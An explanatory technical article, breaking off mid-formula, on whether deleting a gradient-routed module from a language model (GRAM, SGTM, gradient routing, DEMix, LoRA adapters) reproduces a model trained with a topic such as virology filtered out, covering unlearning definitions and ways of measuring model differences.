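# Does removing a topic from a model's training data match deleting a localised module, and how is the match tested?

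## The question and the three models compared

Large language models acquire their abilities from their training text, so leaving a subject out of that text is the most direct way to get a model that lacks knowledge of it. Developers consider this mainly for dual-use subjects, which have both beneficial and harmful uses. Virology is the usual example, because the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with that needed to develop a biological weapon.

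A developer who wants a model that knows no virology can filter the virology papers out of the training corpus and train on the rest. Alternatively, the developer can train on everything, but so that virology text mostly changes one marked set of weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and then set those weights to zero. The question is whether the two procedures produce the same model.

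Filtering is the simpler choice when a developer needs only one model. It requires a separate training run for each version, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models if a developer wants several, such as one with virology for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and one without it for everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that gives each sensitive subject its own small set of removable weights. With four such sets, each present or absent, a single run produces sixteen possible versions of the model, where filtering would need sixteen runs. The work comes from the company AE Studio in collaboration with the AI developer Anthropic. Roland and colleagues call it preliminary in their blog post and say that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

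### Terms

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities. For a passage of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(actual token | tokens before it).

Lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the actual token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 at that position, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6.

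Training repeats one step many times. The training program takes a batch of text, computes the loss, and calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight alone rose slightly. It then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the effect of one document soon mixes with the effects of the others. An ordinary model therefore has no obvious set of weights to delete to remove a topic.

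The *forget set* is the training data on the topic the developer wants to remove, here the virology papers. The *retain set* is all the other training data, whose effect the developer wants to keep. A *module* is a marked set of weights meant to hold one topic, and the *core* is all the weights outside the modules. *Deletion* means setting a module's weights or its output to zero. Gradient routing trains the modules by using the label on each training example to choose which weights that example may update.

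### Two models to compare, and a third for scale

Researchers compare a filtered model, trained from scratch on the retain set alone, with a model that trained on both sets and then had its module deleted. They run both models on the same held-out text, which neither trained on, and compare the results separately for virology and for everything else, since a single average would hide the effect. In one experiment by Roland and colleagues, virology made up about 40 million training tokens against 16 billion tokens of general text and code, a ratio of 0.25%.

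Two models are not enough to interpret the result, however. Suppose that on held-out virology papers the filtered model has a loss of 2.80 and the model after deletion a loss of 2.82. Whether that is a good match depends on the all-data baseline, an ordinary model trained on the forget and retain sets together. If the baseline's loss is 2.40, virology training was worth 0.40, and deletion took away all of that and a trifle more. If the baseline's loss is 2.79, the virology papers taught it next to nothing measurable, and the agreement between the other two models means very little. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

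| Model | Training data | Change after training | Use in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | Retain set | None | Reference for successful removal |
| Model after deletion | Forget and retain sets | Module set to zero | The model under test |
| All-data baseline | Forget and retain sets | None | Shows how much there was to remove |

A virology loss after deletion that is lower than the filtered model's suggests that the core learned some virology. A higher loss suggests that deletion also removed general abilities needed to predict virology text. This is still a failure to reproduce the filtered model, though a developer worried only about misuse may not mind it. Comparison with the baseline on the remaining subjects also shows how much each method reduces general performance.

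### How retraining became the reference

The practice of judging removal against a model never trained on the data predates the current interest in dual-use knowledge. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) addressed users who withdraw their personal data and attackers who plant misleading samples in a training set. Retraining without that data was the obvious remedy, but it was slow. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took more than a day to retrain on a real data set.

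Their faster method works for learning algorithms that use the data only through a small number of sums. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, is calculated from counts of how many training samples are malicious and how many malicious samples contain a given feature. To remove a sample, one subtracts it from each count that includes it and recomputes the probabilities. This gives the same model as retraining without the sample, and for Zozzle the update took less than a second.

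Deep neural networks do not fit this scheme well, because each gradient depends on weights that earlier data have already shaped. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) instead reorganised training so that less of it has to be repeated. Their procedure, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange of gradients between models. It adds each shard's data in slices, saves the weights before each new slice, and combines the trained models' outputs by vote. When somebody withdraws a data point, the operator retrains only the model for that shard, starting from the last weights saved before the point's slice was added.

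This saves time but lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies greatly with the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed removal requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a data set of purchases and 2.45 times faster on images of house numbers, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder data set, removal was 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Each shard model had too little data to learn a difficult task well, although starting from an already trained model recovered most of the loss.

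SISA can remove data exactly because its models share nothing, so a document in one shard cannot affect the models trained on the others. A module is meant to provide similar isolation inside a single network, but it works alongside a core that handles every kind of text. Deleting the module is therefore exact only if the forget set has left no trace in that core. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition between removal methods, notes that the only known exact approach for networks of this kind was to retrain all or part of the model.

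### Three meanings of "the same model"

Two models could be called "the same" if every weight has the same value. Cao and Yang's subtraction achieves this for naive Bayes, and no further test is needed because two copies of one model behave alike on any input. This standard is usually too strict for neural networks. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so even two filtered models end up with different weights if their random seeds differ. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that different weights therefore don't prove that the training data differed. The two models being compared may also differ in shape. In the story experiments by Roland and colleagues, the feed-forward layers of the core were 1,856 units wide and those of the filtered models were 2,048.

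The remedy is to compare the two procedures and not two individual models. Each procedure, run again and again with fresh seeds, produces a probability distribution over models. Bourtoule and colleagues require the two distributions to be identical. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, use an approximate version, which they credit to Ginart and colleagues and which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much any one record can affect a result. Let F be the random model that filtering produces and M the random model that remains after deletion. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set R of possible models,

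Pr[F ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M ∈ R] + δ, and

Pr[M ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F ∈ R] + δ.

In words, the two procedures must be about equally likely to produce a model with any given property. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional absolute difference, which matters mostly for rare outcomes. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if filtering yields a model with some property in 20 percent of runs, deletion must do so in between 18.1 and 22.1 percent of runs. Setting both numbers to zero restores the requirement that the distributions be identical.

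The definition does not specify how the reference model should be trained, so *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) refers to a "suitable" retraining procedure. For a modular model, the reference could be an ordinary network or one with the same modular layout. Neel and colleagues also distinguish a requirement on everything the developer stores from a weaker requirement on what the developer releases. A developer who deletes the virology module from the public version but keeps a copy for the vetted laboratory could meet only the weaker requirement, and outsiders would have to trust that the stored copy stays secure.

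The remaining meaning concerns behaviour on chosen inputs. Cao and Yang had already measured the share of test inputs on which the altered system and the retrained one gave the same prediction. It was 100 percent for three of their four systems and 99.4 percent for a spam filter. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give a version for models with numerical outputs. For test inputs x₁ to xₘ they compute

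d = (1/m) · Σ ‖prediction of the altered model on xᵢ − prediction of the retrained model on xᵢ‖²

and count the models as equivalent when d does not exceed a stated tolerance. Their impossibility result applies to methods that alter a finished model using only the forget set, and they expressly leave aside methods that prepare for removal during training, as modules do.

Matching behaviour is the weakest of these standards, but it is the one that experiments on language models test. If two procedures produce identical distributions over models, they also produce identical distributions of behaviour. However, models that agree on a test set may still differ on other inputs or respond differently to further training. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) observes that most work on removal checks the (ε, δ) definition empirically rather than proving that it holds. Even an empirical check needs many models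 from each procedure, and each language model requires a full training run. Roland and colleagues trained three models per condition at sizes below 2 billion parameters and one at 2 billion and above, which is enough to compare average losses but far too few to estimate a distribution over models. Their claim that GRAM closely matches filtering is about cross-entropy loss on particular collections of text. This criterion is even weaker than Yu and colleagues', because two models can reach the same average loss while making different predictions.

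### What a filtered model still knows

A filtered model is trained without the forget set, but it can still learn about the topic from the retain set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a measure of memorisation: the probability that a model predicts an example correctly when the example was in its training data, minus the probability when it was not. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" scores high because a model would not predict that label without training on that example. A typical, correctly labelled cat scores close to zero because the model can learn the label from the other cats in the data. Filtering removes only this difference, so the model keeps whatever it can learn from the retain set.

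Language models can still predict text fairly well on a topic that was withheld from training or removed by deleting a module. Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and withheld certain story topics. They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that a baseline model trained on all the data needed to reach the tested model's loss. On the withheld topics, the filtered models averaged 0.78, meaning they predicted those stories as well as the baseline did 78 percent of the way through its training. GRAM with the corresponding modules deleted averaged 0.77. Stories about aliens share most of their vocabulary and grammar with other children's stories, and a virology paper likewise contains much ordinary English, general biology and statistics. The ratio on withheld topics fell with larger models trained on real text. The researchers suspect that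 general language accounts for most of the baseline's progress at small scale and that specialist knowledge accounts for more of it at larger scale. They caution in their blog post that the larger models are still better at the withheld subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

The filtered model therefore shows what the forget set contributed, but not whether the remaining knowledge is harmless. A model could match it perfectly after a deletion and still work out dangerous virology from general biology. The comparison also depends on how complete the forget set is. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything that the training data taught about a concept. The two are the same when the forget set contains every example of the concept. If the developer has found only half of the virology papers,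 a model trained without that half still learns virology from the rest, and matching it would achieve only untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues also mention edge detection in images, an ability that may arise from so many different examples that there is no natural subset of the data to leave out. In that case, retraining can't provide a reference model.

Some researchers therefore try to improve on filtering rather than reproduce its effects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which also confines a topic to removable weights, reports a better trade-off than filtering between losing the topic and keeping everything else. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main baseline and investigates whether the excluded data could instead help make a model harder to fine-tune on the topic. In both cases, success would mean differing from the filtered model in a way the developer prefers, so it would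 not be evidence that deletion and filtering produce the same model.

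## How a topic is confined to removable weights, and when deleting them is exact

Deleting the module is inexact if topic text has affected the core's weights. This happens directly when the training program uses topic text to update the core. It can also happen through the module, if the module runs while the core trains on other text, because the module's output changes the core's errors and therefore what the core learns from that text.

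The methods below all modify the transformer, the usual design for language models. A transformer looks up an embedding (a list of numbers) for each token and revises those numbers in a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, whose parallel heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token position separately. Inside the feed-forward layer, one weight matrix, the up-projection, computes the values of many hidden units, and a second, the down-projection, turns those values into the layer's output.

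In each training step, a forward pass computes the loss, a backward pass computes the gradients, and an optimiser changes the weights. A developer can alter either pass according to the batch's label.

### Masking gradients inside one network

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, left the forward pass alone and altered the backward pass. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input. At each node v of the network, it adds up the contributions from every node u that uses v's output. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α, which the developer chooses for each data point:

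routed ∂L/∂v = Σ over u of α(v,u) · routed ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks that path. In practice, the researchers masked the outputs of only a few layers. They replaced a layer's output a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The sum equals a for any mask m, so masking does not change the model's prediction.

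Expand, Route, Ablate, a procedure for removing a topic, starts by adding new hidden units to chosen layers of an untrained model. During training, retain-set tokens run through all the units and update all of them. Selected tokens in the forget set also run through all the units, but for these tokens the developer reduces the learning rate of the original units in the chosen layers, sometimes below zero. A negative rate pushes those units towards worse predictions on the topic. After training, the developer deletes the added units and briefly fine-tunes the model on retain data to repair the damage from the deletion.

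To remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. The other tokens in virology text trained the network as usual.

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, masks the gradients of weights instead of the gradients of activations, which are the values that layers pass on. In every block it reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units, out of 2,048 or 4,096, as the module. The training program treats three classes of text differently:

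- Text labelled as the topic runs through the whole network. The program computes all the gradients and sets the core's to zero before the optimiser acts, so only the module learns from this text.
- Text confidently labelled as something else runs with the module's weights set to zero. Only the core contributes to the prediction, and only the core changes.
- Unlabelled text runs through everything and updates everything.

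A layer with one core unit and one module unit is enough to show why the choice of mask matters. Let the input be x and the two hidden units be h_c = u_c·x and h_m = u_m·x, and let the output be y = w_c·h_c + w_m·h_m. (This leaves out the nonlinear function that real layers apply to hidden units.) If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y on a topic example, the backward pass gives these gradients:

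| Gradient for | Ordinary training | Core activation masked | Core weights masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core up-projection u_c | g·w_c·x | 0 | 0 |
| Core down-projection w_c | g·h_c | g·h_c | 0 |
| Module up-projection u_m | g·w_m·x | g·w_m·x | g·w_m·x |
| Module down-projection w_m | g·h_m | g·h_m | g·h_m |
| Input x, for earlier layers | g·(w_c·u_c + w_m·u_m) | g·w_m·u_m | g·(w_c·u_c + w_m·u_m) |

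With the activation masked, the topic example still changes w_c, because the gradient for w_c uses the value of h_c but does not pass back through it. The mask also removes the core's term from the gradient sent to earlier layers, so module weights there receive a distorted gradient. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives both effects as reasons to mask weights instead. The gradient routing experiments also left whole layers unmasked, so topic text could change the core through those layers too.

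### Separate blocks for each topic

GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, adds small feed-forward networks beside the existing one in every block. The output of the combined layer is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ·Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the core's feed-forward network, each other Eᵢ belongs to one topic, and mᵢ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. The core also includes the embeddings, the attention layers, the output layer and the normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale.

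A topic batch runs through the core and its own module, and always updates that module. A core batch, which contains text on none of the separated topics, always runs through the core and updates it. Two settings control how much the two kinds of training mix. Auxiliary spread, p_as, is the probability that a topic batch also updates the core. Core robustness, p_cr, is the probability that a core batch also switches on one randomly chosen module and updates it along with the core.

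Roland and colleagues used p_as = 0.3 and p_cr = 0.5 for children's stories, and p_as = 0.5 and p_cr = 0.2 in their main experiments on real text. With the real-text settings, every virology batch updates the virology module, and about half also update the core. About 20 of every 100 core batches run with a module on, or about five for each of the four modules. A further setting, p_af, can repeat topic text more often than its natural share, in which case the training program draws less core text to keep the total computation constant.

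An older design, DEMix, separates the feed-forward layers completely by replacing each one with a set of equally large experts, one per domain. Exactly one expert runs on any batch. A virology batch runs through the shared embeddings, the shared attention layers and the virology expert, and updates all of them. A core batch does the same with the core expert. Deletion means discarding the virology expert and running all text through the core expert. DEMix has no common feed-forward network, so the virology expert must learn basic English again from a small amount of virology text. Roland and colleagues give this as the reason for DEMix's poor results.

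### Adding the topic after the core is finished

In the remaining method, Roland and colleagues first train a model on core text alone and freeze its weights, then train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each topic. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. In their model of 800 million parameters, W is 1,600 by 6,400 and BA has a rank of about 128, so B and A together hold about a tenth as many numbers as W.

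In the second phase, training mixes core batches with topic batches so that the adapter does not harm general performance. Both kinds of batch run through the frozen core and the adapter but update only the adapter. Deleting the adapter removes BA and leaves W.

GRAM and this method differ in both the form of the module and the training procedure. To separate the two effects, Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM with adapters as its modules, and trained small feed-forward modules on a frozen core. At 100 million parameters, changing the form of the module made little difference to the results, while changing the procedure made more. An explanation of how closely deletion matches filtering should therefore start with the rules for which weights run and which change.

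### When deletion is exact

The following argument is a deduction from the update rules and does not rest on any experiment. Suppose that the training program follows two strict rules:

1. A topic batch changes only the module and the optimiser's records for the module.
2. A core batch runs with the module off, and changes only the core and the optimiser's records for the core.

The optimiser's records matter because optimisers such as AdamW, which both GRAM and SGTM use, keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. Let c be the core's weights and s the optimiser's records for them. If Bₖ is the k-th core batch, then

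(cₖ, sₖ) = U(cₖ₋₁, sₖ₋₁, Bₖ),

where U stands for one complete training step with the module off. The module's weights do not appear in this formula, and topic batches change neither c nor s.

A filtered run has the same starting weights and learning rates as this run and the same core batches in the same order, but no topic batches. Both runs start with the same c and s. If c and s match after k − 1 core batches, both runs apply the same U to the same inputs, so c and s also match after k. By induction, they match at the end of training, however many topic batches came between the core batches. Deleting the module leaves only the core, which is the filtered model.

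Deleting the module leaves the same weights as training without the topic, apart from rounding differences between computer runs, so the two models are the same in the strictest sense. They would give the same output on every input and respond identically to further training. The module can depend on the core in any way, because its gradients pass through the core's activations. The match requires only that the module not influence the core.

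If virology and cybersecurity text each update only their own module, deleting the cybersecurity module leaves exactly the model that the same modular training would have produced without cybersecurity text. This differs from an ordinary filtered model trained on core and virology text together, where the virology text would have changed every weight. So even under strict rules, a version that keeps a topic does not exactly match an ordinary filtered model. Roland and colleagues still use ordinary filtered models as the reference for these versions.

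### What breaks the match

GRAM departs from the strict rules whenever p_as is above zero, because topic text then changes the core directly. DEMix departs from them on every topic batch, because topic text updates its shared attention layers and embeddings. SGTM protects most of the core from labelled topic text, but all text updates its normalisation weights. In an experiment that removed Spanish from a bilingual model, SGTM also let both languages update the embeddings, because Spanish uses many tokens that English text lacks.

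If the module runs on core batches, deleting it no longer matches filtering the data, even if topic text never updates the core. Suppose the module, after training on virology, helps predict a passage of general biology. The core then trains on a smaller error, so it learns less from that passage than a filtered model would, and deletion removes the module's help. In gradient routing, the module runs on all text. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the module from their 0.7-billion-parameter model, the loss on general educational web text rose by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on virology text. Fine-tuning on general text repaired most of the damage, but the filtered model did not have this extra training step.

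Unlabelled text opens both channels. In SGTM and GRAM, it runs through all the weights and updates all of them, so any topic text among it can change the core. This affects SGTM even when every label is correct. Its developers assigned a random 75 percent of the English text to the unlabelled class in the bilingual experiment, and did the same with 90 percent of the non-biology text in an experiment on Wikipedia, so most of the core's training took place with the module running. Cloud and colleagues proposed that unlabelled topic text tends to update a module that already holds the topic, which they call absorption, and gradient measurements in *Beyond Data Filtering* support this. Absorption limits the harm, but deleting the module is still not exact.

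The optimiser can break the match less visibly. For each weight, AdamW keeps an average a of past gradients. With the setting that both SGTM and GRAM use, a new gradient g changes it to

a ← 0.9·a + 0.1·g,

and the weight then moves by an amount that depends on a. Setting g to zero on a topic batch does not stop this movement, because nine tenths of the old average remains. AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A core with zeroed gradients therefore still drifts during topic batches, by an amount that depends on when those batches occur, though not on what they contain. A program avoids the drift if it gives the core its own optimiser and skips that optimiser's step. GRAM has a separate AdamW optimiser for the core and for each module, a practice that Roland and colleagues credit to the SGTM work.

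Topic gradients can also enter the core's update when one optimiser step combines core and topic batches. To save memory, training programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before changing any weights. Roland and colleagues consider this leak largely harmless, since p_as already lets topic text update the core, and worry more that core gradients dilute the small modules' training. They wrote a version that freezes the weights each small batch should not change. They used it for the stories and for their 5-billion-parameter models, but not for the smaller GRAM models in the same scaling experiment.

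Gradient clipping can let topic text affect the core even when the core and the module each have the correct sum. Clipping scales gradients down when their total length exceeds a limit, which is 1.0 in GRAM. Suppose that in one step the core's gradient has length 0.8 and the module's has length 0.9. Each is under the limit, but their combined length is √(0.64 + 0.81), or about 1.2, so the topic text causes the program to shrink the core's gradient by 17 percent. Clipping the gradient of each set of weights separately avoids this.

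The last group of differences comes from the filtered model's training. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM's developers trained the filtered models for as many steps as the others, replacing the missing biology with more general text. The filtered models were therefore trained on more general text than SGTM's core, for reasons unrelated to isolation. GRAM uses more weights per step than an ordinary model of the same core size, so Roland and colleagues shortened its training to equalise computation. Learning rates also change over a run, so a schedule that counts topic steps gives the core batches different rates from one that doesn't. In the story experiments, the core was also narrower than the filtered models, so an exact match was impossible.

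The table applies the two main conditions to each method as the researchers ran it.

| Method | Does topic text change the core? | Does the module run while the core learns from other text? | Model after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | Yes, through unmasked layers, down-projections and unselected tokens | Always | Approximate, then fine-tuned |
| SGTM | Through normalisation weights, unlabelled topic text and, in one experiment, embeddings | On 75 or 90 percent of it | Approximate |
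| GRAM | On 30 or 50 percent of topic batches | On 50 or 20 percent of core batches | Approximate |
| DEMix | Always, through attention layers and embeddings | No | Approximate |
| LoRA on a frozen core | No | No, the core has stopped learning | Exactly the core-only model |

GRAM could meet the strict rules if p_as and p_cr were both zero, the labels were complete, and it used separate clipping and gradient sums. SGTM could meet them if it ran all other text with the module off, kept topic text from updating the embeddings and normalisation weights, and skipped the core's optimiser step on topic batches. DEMix cannot meet them while all domains train its attention layers.

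Deleting the LoRA adapters returns exactly the core-only model that the developer froze, but that model may have had less training than the filtered model it is compared with, because the adapters use part of the same computing budget. In the story experiments, the four topics make up about 8 percent of the data if the 48 categories are of similar size. The adapter phase used two core batches for every topic batch, so it took roughly a quarter of all the training steps. On real text, where the topics amounted to 1 percent of the core data and the ratio was one to one, the same arithmetic puts the adapter phase at only 2 to 3 percent of the steps. The frozen core should therefore fall noticeably short of a fully trained filtered model on the stories, but hardly at all on real text.

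### What strict separation costs

The advantage of a module over filtering is that one training run produces versions of the model both with and without the topic, but strict separation makes the version with the topic worse.

With full masking on Wikipedia, SGTM produced a model that, before deletion, predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent less computation. A vetted laboratory would receive this version. *Beyond Data Filtering* also reports a looser variant, in which biology text may update the embeddings and the down-projections. This variant reduced the computation penalty before deletion from 85 to 30 percent. After deletion, its penalty on biology was 88 percent, against 95 percent for filtering, so it retained somewhat more biology. The looser variant also had four times as many hidden units in its module, so the improvement before deletion can't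 be put down to the masks alone.

Roland and colleagues measured the effect of each GRAM setting on children's stories. They raised p_as from 0 to 1 while holding p_cr at 0.5, and report compute ratios:

| Text | p_as = 0 | p_as = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics whose module is on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics whose module is off | 0.69 | 0.89 |

At p_as = 0 the core learns nothing from stories on the separated topics, not even the ordinary English they share with the other stories. When topic text updates the core, performance improves on everything, including the topics deletion is supposed to remove. The researchers recommend a p_as between 0.3 and 0.5 as a compromise.

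This compromise can also make the match with filtering look better than it is. GRAM with p_as = 0.3 scored close to the filtered models on withheld topics (0.77 against 0.78) and on core stories (0.94 against 0.96). With p_as = 0, it was further below filtering on both. Letting topic text into the core thus brought GRAM closer to filtering, although the argument for exact deletion requires keeping that text out. GRAM's core may have been slightly weaker in general, because it was narrower and often trained with a module running, and the topic updates may have made up for this. Two differences from filtering can therefore offset each other in the average loss, so close agreement does not prove that the core is free of the topic.

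Core robustness instead helps the model handle ordinary text while a module is on. At p_cr = 0, with p_as at 0.3, the core scored 0.98 on core stories with every module deleted but only 0.87 with one module on. A module trained only on its own topic still adds its output when the model processes ordinary text, and training has not corrected that output. The vetted laboratory's version must handle both ordinary text and virology, so the developers accept some mixing. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, both scores were about 0.93. At p_cr = 1, the core had come to depend on the modules, and its score after deletion fell to 0.79. Roland and colleagues varied one setting at a time, so neither series includes the case the exact argument describes, where both settings are zero.

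Gradient routing raised the loss on retain stories more when the topic made up a larger share of the training data. In a story experiment in the first version of the paper by Cloud and colleagues, the forget set was 21 percent of the training data, and the loss on retain stories was 1.67 after deletion and fine-tuning, compared with 1.59 for an ordinary model. The gap was negligible when the forget set was 5 percent of the data or less.

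Freezing the core avoids the mixing, but the training compute must then be divided between the core and the adapters. In the story experiments, Roland and colleagues gave the core a larger share, which raised its score from 0.82 to 0.90 but lowered the score on topics with their adapter on from 1.06 to 0.90. The adapters also train separately, so they don't adjust to one another. When the researchers switched on several at once in their real-text model, performance generally fell, whereas GRAM's modules worked together without a drop in performance.

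## How the difference between two models is measured and tested

Of the methods above, only deleting an adapter from a frozen core returns an exact copy of a known model. For the others, researchers have to measure how far the model after deletion is from the filtered one. Two models can match on one measure and differ on another. Filtered models trained the same way with different random seeds also differ from each other. This difference, called seed noise, gives a scale for judging the measured distance, and an inexact method cannot reasonably be expected to come closer to filtering than that.

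### Loss on each topic

The simplest measure is the loss gap. For a topic t,

gap(t) = loss of the model after deletion on t − loss of the filtered model on t,

with both losses taken on the same held-out text. The gap depends only on the probability that each model gives to the token that actually comes next, averaged over the whole text. Suppose one model gives the two tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.25 and 0.25, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.125. Both have a loss of 1.39, so the gap is zero, although they disagree at both positions.

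Two models can also differ on the removed topic because one is weaker overall. *Beyond Data Filtering* checks for this by tracking retain loss and forget loss through training and comparing the models where their retain losses are equal. It reports that in one bilingual experiment, with 1 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the finished SGTM model predicted English only about as well as the model trained on filtered data did 80 percent of the way through its run. Comparing the two finished models would have counted some of SGTM's general weakness as successful removal. At equal English loss, SGTM still had the higher loss on Spanish.

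Deletion can also raise the loss without removing much knowledge. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose deletion lowers the logits of all Spanish tokens by the same amount, so that in a Spanish passage their combined probability falls from nearly 1 to 0.001. The loss on each Spanish token rises by ln 1000 (about 6.9), but the model still ranks the Spanish tokens in the same order relative to each other. Anyone with access to the logits could reverse the change by adding that amount back to the Spanish tokens' logits.

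*Beyond Data Filtering* therefore reports most of its losses after calibration with a logit bias, which its developers train once the model is finished. If z_v is the model's logit for token v, the calibrated probability is

p(v | context) = exp(z_v + b_v) / Σ over w of exp(z_w + b_w).

The bias b_v is the same in every context. It can restore the overall frequency of Spanish words but can't supply Spanish grammar, so a loss that stays high after calibration is better evidence of missing knowledge than a high uncalibrated loss. The filtered model needs to be calibrated too, since it may also give very low probabilities to words that were rare in its training data. But the calibrated loss describes an adjusted model, not the one a developer would release, and a fixed bias can't correct suppression that depends on context. Calibration also adds settings to choose, which is why SGTM's developers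 left it out when they measured leakage, the share of unlabelled topic text that in effect reaches the core.

An average loss does not show which tokens account for it. If loss rises by 8 on 5 percent of the tokens in a biology article, the mean rises by 0.4, the same as if loss rose by 0.4 on every token. In the first case, the model still predicts the other 95 percent of the article as well as it did before. To rule out the first case, SGTM's developers plotted the calibrated loss of every token in the biology test articles. After deletion, more tokens had moderately high losses, and there was no long tail of extreme values.

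Roland and colleagues looked at individual words instead. In a sentence about the latency of a herpes virus, deleting GRAM's virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed it on grammatical words. But they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, so the examples can't show how common it is. Plotting losses over a whole test set avoids that problem, but two models can have identical plots and still have high losses on different tokens. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each token before plotting would reveal these differences.

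### Comparing whole predictions

All measures based on loss ignore the probabilities of tokens that did not occur. In this invented example, the actual next token is "RNA" and the vocabulary has only three words:

| Next token | Filtered model | Model after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| RNA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| protein | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| music | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both models have a loss of 0.69, but the model after deletion considers "music" four times as likely as "protein".

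The mean squared distance, which Yu and colleagues use for models with numerical outputs, does detect the disagreement. For these probabilities it is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and one would average such values over many positions. However, it barely reflects changes in small probabilities. If the probability of a specialist term falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, the squared distance grows by about 0.000001, although the loss rises by 4.6 wherever that term occurs. Applying the formula to logits has a different problem, because adding the same constant to every logit can produce a large distance without changing any prediction.

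The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios of probabilities. With F for the filtered model and M for the model after deletion, its value at one position is

KL(F‖M) = Σ over v of F(v) · ln[F(v) / M(v)].

In the example this is 0.4 · ln 4 + 0.1 · ln 0.25, or about 0.42. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It isn't symmetric, because it weights each token by F's probability. KL(F‖M) grows large when M assigns almost no probability to a token that is likely under F, and KL(M‖F) grows large in the reverse case, so a careful comparison reports both.

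If the filtered model had generated the test text, the expected loss gap would equal KL(F‖M). On text written by people, the gap can be zero or negative while the divergence is large. The divergence is therefore a stricter test than the loss gap of whether two models behave alike, but it covers only the contexts in the test set. When a model generates long text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so small differences can accumulate. The divergence also does not predict how the models would respond to further training, which a relearning test measures directly.

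Researchers can also compare the models' internal representations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by running both models on the same n inputs and recording the activations of one layer in each. These form two matrices, X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting the mean of every column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (This is the linear version.) The result is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The layers may have different widths, which is convenient for comparing a narrow core with a wider filtered model.

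*AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a work on locating memory traces in trained weights, notes that matching a layer's internal values is a stricter condition than matching its output. A centered kernel alignment (CKA) score of 1 does not meet that condition, because CKA ignores rotations, which change the values that later layers receive. CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, so a rare topic that occupies a few minor directions could disappear with little effect on the score. A low score does not establish that two models behave differently, because models with different starting weights may represent the same knowledge differently and behave alike. CKA can help find the layer where two models diverge, but a high score is weak evidence that they are equivalent.

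### The compute ratio

A loss gap of 0.1 does not mean the same thing everywhere. Loss falls quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so the last 0.1 costs far more computation than the first. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into amounts of training. For each topic they fit a curve L(s) to the all-data baseline's loss after s training steps. The inverse curve, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps at which the baseline had any given loss, and

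compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

Suppose that the baseline's loss on virology follows

L(s) = 1.5 + 10 · s^(−0.25)

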